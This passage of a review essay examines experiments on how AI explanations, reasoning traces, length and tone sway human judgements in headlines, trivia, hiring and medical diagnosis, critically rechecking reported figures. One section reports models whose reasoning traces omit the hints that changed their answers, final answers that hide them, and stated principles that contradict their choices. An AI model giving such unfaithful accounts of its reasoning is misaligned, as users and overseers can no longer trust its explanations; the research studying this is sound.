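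Part of the difference may come from the labels, which everyone in this comparison also saw. Many people probably leaned towards the truth before they saw any feedback. Honest feedback would have matched their view and given them little reason to change their ratings, while deceptive feedback contradicted it. The scale also limited how far honest feedback could shift ratings. People who saw an honest label on a false headline already rated it 1.68 on average, and the lowest possible rating was 1.

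The explanations also differed in the information they gave. Danry and colleagues imagine someone who asks an AI whether vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI says yes, because lyophilization and chromatography, two processes used in making vaccines, add to greenhouse gas emissions. The processes are real, but there is no evidence that they contribute significantly to emissions. Like the arguments for Theta's wrong answers, this claim would be relevant evidence if it were true. An honest explanation of something the reader already believes may contain less new information.

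False but relevant content could therefore explain the result at least as well as form does. The technical terms may also have impressed people, as irrelevant neuroscience does, but the experiment did not vary them separately.

Arguments can also change people's minds about everyday questions that they could judge for themselves. *Arguments that Alter Minds (2025)* reports 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people read a language model's argument for the answer, against it, or both. These arguments could make people more accepting of implausible answers.

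### Reasons that don't support the conclusion

Danry and colleagues also compared logically valid explanations with invalid ones. They called an explanation valid if the AI's label would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. For example, if an AI labels the headline "City bans all bicycles" as false, a valid explanation would be "This is false because cycling is still legal in the city." "This is false because many residents enjoy cycling" would be invalid, since residents could enjoy cycling even if the city had banned it.

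Both sentences have the form of a reason, but people did not always find the two kinds equally convincing. When the AI called a false headline true, the average rating was 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one, a difference of 0.23 points. Under honest feedback, ratings were instead 0.12 points higher with invalid explanations. The researchers tested the difference between these two effects, which was 0.35 points and significant (p = 0.02).

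This counts against the view that any reason will do, since at least some readers must have responded to the explanation's content. But the effect did not appear when the AI called a true headline false, where the averages were 2.48 with valid explanations and 2.46 with invalid ones. Validity also had no significant effect for the trivia statements.

The positive result also has a weakness. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. People may have found some of those headlines less believable to begin with. The contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment had the same weakness.

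It is also unclear whose ratings the analysis covers. The paper says it includes only people who saw explanations, but the results table lists 11,780 observations, the total for people with and without them. The averages also suggest that the analysis included people who saw only labels. People who saw deceptive explanations of true headlines gave them an average rating of 2.36, which can't be the average of two groups at 2.48 and 2.46. If so, the analysis may understate the effect of validity, because many of the ratings came from people who never read the explanations. It may also partly measure differences between the headlines.

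Validity in this strict sense also differs from informativeness. A circular explanation such as "This is false because it isn't true" is valid, since a statement always implies itself, and the placebic text in many experiments would also count as valid. Much good evidence would not, because a reliable witness's report makes a claim more probable without guaranteeing it. The comparison therefore tests whether people notice how a reason relates to the conclusion, not whether they notice that the reason is empty.

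### Judging logic when asked to

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) ran a more balanced test of whether people notice bad logic. They showed 505 people in the United States 32 news stories each, with a reader's comment under every story. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to that tradition. Each story appeared with a fallacious comment for some participants and a sound one for others, which avoids comparing different headlines.

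People rated each comment's logic on a five-point scale. Sound comments averaged 3.84 across the experiment, while fallacious comments averaged 2.40 among people who did not know who had written them. The difference is large, so people can recognise bad reasoning in ordinary arguments.

They were much worse at it when the researchers labelled the comments as written by a human. The same fallacious comments then averaged 3.35, while ratings of sound comments changed little. A label that credited a human with AI assistance had much the same effect. People who saw either label also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues take as a sign of less careful thought.

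These results fit Langer's position that people sometimes examine reasons and sometimes don't. They also suggest that the believed source of the ideas affects this, since participants seem to have scrutinized less when they thought a human had supplied them. However, participants had read an introduction to fallacies and knew that their task was to judge logic, so someone who reads comments for other reasons may notice less. The experiment also did not measure whether the comments changed anyone's mind about the news.

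### Length

A long explanation can persuade because it contains more reasons or because it looks thorough. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations and measured how confident people became in a language model's answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all well behind current ones. The questions covered academic subjects and trivia, and most participants had little expertise in them.

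In the main test of length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short explanation, or only a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The median for statements of confidence alone was 9 words.

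People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues reported Bayes factors of 25 for the first difference and more than 100 for the second, which means the data were that many times as probable if there was a difference as if there was none.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by about four to one.

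The researchers conclude that readers processed explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate length. One question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The correct answer was that both carts then have the same velocity. The short explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is wrong because collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. The long explanation was that the carts stick together and, because their masses differ, can't have the same momentum or kinetic energy, which were two of the other options.

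A physics student would have good reason to find the longer version more convincing. For other questions, the extra sentences may have given equally detailed support for a wrong answer. The low AUC shows that the extra text did not help readers identify errors. But as in the study by Kim and colleagues, readers may still have been responding to its content.

The comparison between short explanations and bare statements does not isolate length either, because the bare statements give no reason at all.

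Researchers can isolate the effect of length only by padding a text with words that add no information. A 2023 experiment by Goldberg and others came closer to this with reviews of scientific papers. According to Steyvers and colleagues, who cite it, readers found longer reviews more persuasive and informative even when the information stayed the same. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins had also found higher ratings for longer explanations in their work on neuroscience. There is thus some evidence that length itself makes a text seem better, but less evidence that padding alone makes people believe an AI's answer.

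Length may matter more with language models because of how developers train them. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. They hypothesize, but did not test, that training models on these preferences may lead the models to write longer and more convincing explanations whether or not the answers are reliable.

### Statements of confidence

The same experiment also varied how sure the model sounded. Its text said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer, and each step up raised people's confidence. The Bayes factor for every step was above 100 in each of the three groups of participants.

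The researchers instructed the models to express a given level of certainty, so the wording did not depend on how likely the answer was to be correct. Participants could not have known this. A person who becomes more confident after reading "I am sure" has understood the sentence and taken it as information about the answer, which is different from responding to tone.

The instructions also changed more than the statement of confidence. In the cart example, the short "not sure" version gave a reason for doubt, that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision. Only the versions without explanations varied the wording and nothing else.

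Such wording can help people if it is accurate. Language models assign probabilities to possible answers, and these probabilities separated right from wrong answers with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Steyvers and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of explanations that used "not sure" for low probabilities, "somewhat sure" for middle ones and "sure" for high ones, by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the probability.

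In these ratings, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy better, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, but their choices were no more accurate. They could see that the model was probably wrong but did not know enough to find the right answer.

### Persuasive language

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of explanations in decisions about people. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

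One group saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers asked GPT-4o to use "a persuasive style" for the somewhat persuasive texts and "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the extremely persuasive ones. The extremely persuasive text about one woman called her "a beacon of success and prosperity". The three kinds of text had similar average lengths and reading levels.

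The researchers predicted that more persuasive texts would make people follow the AI more often, decide less accurately and have worse confidence calibration. Calibration is good when people are more confident in the decisions they get right than in those they get wrong.

| What people saw | Reliance, compared with prediction alone | Accuracy | Confidence calibration | Did better than the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
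| Prediction alone | baseline | baseline | baseline | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | higher (p = 0.03) | no detectable difference | no detectable difference | 31.2% |
| Somewhat persuasive | probably higher (p < 0.09) | no detectable difference | no detectable difference | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive | no significant increase reported | no detectable difference | no detectable difference | 23.8% |

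The neutral explanation produced the clearest increase in reliance, and stronger wording did not increase it further. The researchers had expected the opposite, and the result counts against the idea that forceful language makes people follow advice. The number of people who did better than the AI did not differ statistically significantly across conditions.

The neutral explanation's effect is more relevant to the argument about presence. The explanation mostly repeated facts that participants could already see in a table, such as that the student had never failed a class and had missed school only twice. That makes it closer to a placebic explanation than most AI explanations are. But it also showed which facts mattered and which outcome they supported, which may have helped participants who were unsure how to weigh them. A version that just repeated the table would help separate the effect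 of this guidance from the effect of an explanation's presence.

Accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because people also followed more of the AI's wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong. Even if reliance had risen by 5 percentage points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points, which would have been hard to detect.

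Marusich and colleagues warn that their extreme texts were not a pure test of persuasiveness because they contained exaggerated and manipulative language. One text called any doubt about the student's success "a baseless attack". Readers may have recognised the manipulation and resisted it. The instruction to use fallacies also changed the logic of the texts, so the comparison mixes wording with content.

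People took the longest to decide after the extreme explanations, even though the timer started only when the whole text had appeared. They evidently did not accept those explanations automatically. They may have been weighing the argument, or the style may have distracted or confused them.

Presenting the same information as a story may affect opinions more than decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and others in which language models turned technical explanations into narratives. One version used numerical scores for how much each fact had contributed to a prediction. General users found the narrative more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, and their understanding of the model tended to improve greatly. But the narratives made no difference to whether users' decisions agreed with the AI's. The improved understanding suggests that the narratives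 changed more than the style.

Emotional wording seems to make faulty reasoning harder to notice without making it much more convincing. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred (2025)*, language models rewrote fallacious arguments to make them more emotional. People were worse at detecting the fallacies in the rewritten arguments, especially those with loaded words, but found them only slightly more convincing. People who perceived fear or sadness in an argument detected fallacies less well than those who perceived enjoyment, although people who perceived any of these emotions tended to rate the argument as more convincing. These findings about particular emotions are correlational, so they don't show that the emotions caused the differences.

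## Reasoning displayed by language models

Many language models now write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question. This helps with difficult problems because the model can build later steps on earlier ones. Some products show users the whole trace, while others show a model-written summary. A model can also write an explanation after it answers, if the user asks for one.

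A model's reasoning trace comes before its answer and can affect it. A summary of the trace may leave out the step that mattered, and an explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it. Users may not know which of these they are reading. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 gives access to the trace itself.

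### Can a model explain its own answer?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the reasons a model gives for its output do not explain that output. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts text that fits the request. It has no access to the parameters or internal activity behind the first answer, so it cannot report them. Asking for the answer and the reasons together may improve the answer, but it does not solve this problem. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

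Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that they could find it in legal databases. Sarkar also cites the photocopier experiment and the diet app study as evidence that irrelevant or meaningless reasons sway people. Those studies support this less strongly than he suggests, but his argument about faithfulness doesn't depend on them.

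Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations of their own answers carry any information about how they decide. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, what the first model would say about a similar case, such as a patient of a different age. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that was achieved with the explanation. A rise from 80% to 85% is 5 of a possible 20 points, so it scores 25%.

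The explanations of all 18 models helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This counts against the strong form of Sarkar's claim, because a model's own explanation should not help more than another model's if it is unconnected to how the model decides. But this does not show that the models inspected their own computations, because the same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, so both may reflect the same tendencies.

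Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

Researchers usually test whether a trace is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace describes that influence.

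In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran the best-known tests of whether models' displayed reasoning acknowledges hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged these hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded only correct outcomes raised these rates modestly before they levelled off.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Depending on the model, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. Traces acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a statement that the model had chosen the suggested option in an earlier conversation.

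DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier figure. It had not necessarily become more faithful, since Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Measured faithfulness depends on the scoring method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, two of the methods gave 54% and 97%. The stricter method tested whether the trace relied on the hint, while the looser one mostly checked for a mention of it. A trace that notes the professor's opinion but reaches the same option by other steps could therefore pass the looser test and fail the stricter one.

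A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a final answer may omit the hint because it omits most of the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint changed it.

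Newer measurements of faithfulness also vary with the type of influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), the traces of 15 models were more likely to state a preference when it came from the user than when it came through a tool. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with hints that a model must work out, and concludes from eleven models that traces remain useful for monitoring in the second case. It also describes traces that start with the planted answer and then add step-by-step reasoning, which makes them close to after-the-fact explanations even though they come before the final answer.

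Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each answer.

### Persuasion by an unfaithful trace

Like any unfaithful explanation, a reasoning trace that omits what determined the model's answer can still persuade readers, either because they find its arguments convincing or because they mistake it for an accurate record of how the model reasoned. Both differ from accepting advice merely because a reason came with it.

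Low faithfulness scores are not evidence that a reasoning trace persuades people by its presence. To learn how traces affect people, researchers have to show people the traces. The scores also don't measure how often traces are unfaithful in ordinary use, because they cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer.

### Reasoning shown to hiring managers

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 new candidates. For each, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision and got no feedback between rounds.

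For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, for education and experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

One group saw a message that the AI was thinking, then only the recommendation. A second group saw brief reasoning. A third saw extensive reasoning, which added two more lines of reasoning to the brief version, both reaching the same recommendation.

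| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The effects of displayed reasoning were small, although Chen and colleagues call it a "powerful persuasive heuristic". Extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2 percentage points in the first half, which is less than half a decision per person over 20 candidates, and by 4.4 points in the second, which is about one decision. All the increases over no reasoning were statistically significant except the one for brief reasoning in the first half (p = 0.053).

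The effect may have been larger in the second half because there was more disagreement to remove. Without reasoning, people disagreed with the AI on 11% of the candidates in the first half and 23% in the second. Extensive reasoning removed a little under a fifth of that disagreement in each half. People with extra knowledge were therefore about as easy to sway as before, although they had a better reason to resist.

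The researchers conclude that displayed reasoning crowds out what people know. The last column of the table supports this, but it measures the gain in accuracy from the first half to the second. Showing reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge, which alone would shrink the gain. The smaller gains therefore overstate how much the reasoning harmed accuracy in the second half.

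The finding about length is more useful for separating form from content. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations made people more confident. In the hiring task, extensive reasoning had more words and more lines of argument than brief reasoning, but the extra length had no detectable effect on agreement, at least once people had seen one line of reasoning.

This result is consistent with a presence effect in which having some reasoning matters but having more does not. It is also consistent with an effect of content, because the first line of reasoning may have contained everything useful about how education and experience had affected past decisions. The experiment could not distinguish these accounts because it had no placebic group, which could have read, "I compared this candidate with the past cases and reached a recommendation."

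### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of displayed reasoning. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were correct. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

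Each of the five groups had 25 people. The first group saw only the answers, the second also saw the full trace, and the third saw the answers with a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, with after-the-fact arguments that the answer was correct. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. If someone judges ten answers correct and four are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Half of the answers in this study were wrong, so a person who guessed would have a false trust of about 50%.

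| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their figures, however, false trust was highest in the group that saw only answers. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. They report no significance tests in the main text.

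The claim that traces made people accept right and wrong answers alike also fits the table poorly. When people saw traces, their acceptance of right answers was about 15 points higher, and their acceptance of wrong answers was no higher. The claim fits one-sided explanations slightly better, since they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4.

Two-sided explanations lowered false trust mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. A one-sided explanation of a wrong answer gives the reader no reason to doubt it, whereas a two-sided one includes objections, one of which may point to the mistake. People who read two-sided explanations also accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answers, perhaps because the supporting arguments kept them from becoming suspicious of everything. Both groups accepted 57.3% of the answers overall,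 so the two-sided explanations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones without making them more willing to agree.

That result, like the one for two-sided highlighting in the study by Bansal and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations persuade simply by being present. It also supports Sarkar's suggestion that a model should decline to explain its own behaviour and instead offer arguments for and against its answer.

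The study is too small to establish any of this firmly. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers is about the size of its standard error. Two-sided explanations produced only one point less false trust than traces, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Traces might do better than two-sided explanations with a more accurate model. If the acceptance rates in the table held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations.

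Participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful, but only 56.5% of the traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided explanations after DeepSeek-R1 had answered. The explanations people found most helpful were therefore plausible but not faithful, since they had no part in the AI's reasoning.

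### Errors and a confident tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in displayed reasoning. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

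Readers reported an error in 69% of the texts with contradictions, 66% of those with invented details, 39% of those with missing steps and 15.5% of the sound texts. Average agreement with the verdict was 4.21 when the reasoning was sound, 4.00 when a step was missing, 3.52 with a contradiction and 3.38 with an invented detail. Although every text gave a reason, its content affected how far readers accepted the verdict. A missing step made little difference to agreement, perhaps because some readers thought it too obvious to need stating.

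The researchers varied tone by changing a few words. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "obvious".

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People read less critically when the tone was confident, reporting fewer errors, but tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust. The size of the effect on error reports is uncertain because the percentages in the table seem to include the sound texts, where reporting an error is a mistake. They are too low to be averages for the flawed texts alone. Part of the effect may be that a confident tone made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

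The study could also have missed a small effect on agreement. When the reasoning was flawed, people who reported an error rated their agreement at 3.30 on average, compared with 4.08 for those who did not. If missing an error caused that whole difference, a 10-percentage-point drop in detection would raise average agreement by only about 0.08 points, far too little for this study to detect. Some of the difference probably arose because people who reject a verdict have more reason to look for mistakes. Park and colleagues also asked about errors before asking about agreement, which may have made people read more critically than usual.

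People can prefer layouts of reasoning that are less helpful for finding errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it with a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but plain step-by-step reasoning helped them more in finding the error. The preferred formats also led them to report errors in correct reasoning more often. The researchers generated a separate text for each format, so the steps may have differed as well as the layout.

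## Doctors and proposal judges who were given AI explanations

Most participants in the experiments so far had little training in the task and little to lose by being wrong. Langer's script hypothesis predicted that empty reasons would fail when someone at the copier asked for a large favour. It also implies that such reasons should rarely sway a doctor making a diagnosis.

The copier study doesn't clearly predict whether an empty explanation would persuade a doctor. At the copier, the person who agreed to a large favour had to wait. A doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis saves effort, and the patient suffers most of the harm if the diagnosis is wrong. An empty reason should fail with the doctor if people start thinking when a decision is important, but it might still work if they start thinking only when agreeing is inconvenient.

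Researchers have tested explained AI advice on physicians, medical students and people who screen funding proposals. None of these experiments included a placebic explanation, so none can separate the effect of an explanation's presence from the effect of its content.

### Laypeople judging moles

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. After a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, the laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave its own answers, ten of them right and two wrong.

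Some people saw only the classifier's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it for an explanation. Its explanations were therefore arguments for the diagnosis and could not show how the classifier had reached it.

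The 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the changes in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

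These figures are differences in percentage points, although the preprint and the press coverage print them with percent signs. For example, the researchers call a rise in average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% a 6.1% increase. The rows also add up only if the figures are percentage points. Ten photographs at +13.4 and two at −21.1 average about +7.7.

Compared with the answer alone, a written explanation raised participants' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated the drop when the AI was wrong at about 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.3. The four groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

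By these figures, written explanations would do more good than harm with any classifier that was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary doctor's visit. Most of the laypeople's improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

One of the misleading explanations shows how content could have produced this pattern. The classifier had labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry was one of the warning signs in the lesson, so someone who changed her mind after reading this and looking at the mole again was using the explanation's content. The researchers found that the explanations rarely described signs that were absent but often cited ones that were only partly present or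 hard to see.

The closest thing to a test of placebic explanations is a comparison of low-quality ones. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness, and the researchers classed it as low-quality if it scored badly on either. When the classifier was right but the explanation was low-quality, people given written explanations did 11.7 points better than those given heat maps and 9.2 points better than those given similar images. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

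These results may reflect a presence effect, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) attributes the laypeople's extra reliance to the "mere presence" of the text. But the low-quality category mixes uninformative texts with inaccurate ones. And the texts were compared with poor heat maps and poor image matches, which may have put people off, as the meaningless boxes did in the experiment by Nourani and colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so form may have contributed too.

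### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

The physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Written explanations did not add to that benefit. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points when clinicians saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and its confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with explanations to 4.4 points better.

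Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by no more than about 2 points, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis has relied on bad advice, but her accuracy doesn't change. The laypeople chose between two answers and were right about 70% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could fall much further.

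The physicians may also have been reluctant to follow the AI at all. They ranked the correct diagnosis first in about 33% of cases when they had its help. Even if the AI was right in all of those cases, they ranked its correct diagnosis first in only about 42% of the cases it got right. Such reluctance would protect them from the AI's errors but also lead them to reject good advice.

The researchers gave the same cases to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got at least some cases right when the AI was right and none when it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students.

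That measure does not distinguish deference from lack of skill. Suppose a physician ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of getting each case right. About 78% of the time, she would miss both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and could then count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had performed worse before they saw any advice.

Even physicians may defer more to an AI when they see its diagnosis before making their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to make their own diagnosis first or to see the AI's first. Among physicians given written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Because the order was random, differences in skill are a less likely cause here. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders.

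Written explanations seemed to help physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. Among laypeople, written explanations of wrong answers made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Physicians can check an explanation against what they know about a disease, which laypeople may be unable to do.

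### Medical students paid for accuracy

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured beliefs directly, which avoids some of these problems. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 diagnostic cases each. The students stated how probable they thought each diagnosis was, saw advice from GPT-4, and then revised their probabilities. They also predicted how much they would learn from the advice.

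The advice was right 73.4% of the time. It either named a diagnosis or gave probabilities, with or without an explanation. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of these four combinations.

The students earned money under a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards people for reporting what they believe. In a simple version, a student who reports a probability *r* that a diagnosis is correct loses (1 − *r*)² if it is correct and *r*² if it is not. If she believes the probability is *q*, her expected loss is *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which is smallest when *r* = *q*.

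Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered accuracy by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. The researchers report a net gain of 3.2 points, but that is roughly the gain from right advice alone (0.734 × 4.3). Subtracting the loss from wrong advice (0.266 × 4.6) leaves a gain of about 1.9 points. The paper's central claim is that explanations make good and bad advice equally persuasive. Even if that is true, explanations helped on average because most of the advice was good.

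The researchers also estimated how accurate GPT-4 would have had to be to justify the changes in students' beliefs. With explanations, students acted as if GPT-4 were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Both figures exceed its true accuracy, which is evidence of overreliance. The researchers describe this inflation as uniform, but students gave noticeably more weight to correct advice, perhaps helped by their own medical knowledge.

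Students who were unsure beforehand changed their minds most. Explained advice raised their accuracy by 13.8 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.4 when it was wrong, while confident students barely changed their minds. This may be because knowledge protects people, but perfectly rational people would also show a similar pattern. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and advice that is 73.4% accurate favours the wrong one. A student who thought them equally likely should fall from 50% to about 27% confidence in the correct diagnosis, while one who was 95% sure of it should fall only to about 87%.

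Advice that named a diagnosis outright changed beliefs more than advice that gave probabilities, and explanations made both kinds more persuasive. The students also underestimated by 23% how much explained advice would sway them.

The explanations pointed to symptoms, so students could have been responding to medical content. The researchers contrast their result with a 2024 study by Graeber, Roth and Schesch, in which people's explanations to one another favoured the spread of accurate information. People in that study gave richer explanations for correct answers than for wrong ones. GPT-4's explanations were almost as rich for wrong answers as for correct ones, so students had less chance to spot bad advice from the quality of its explanation.

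### Screening proposals for a competition

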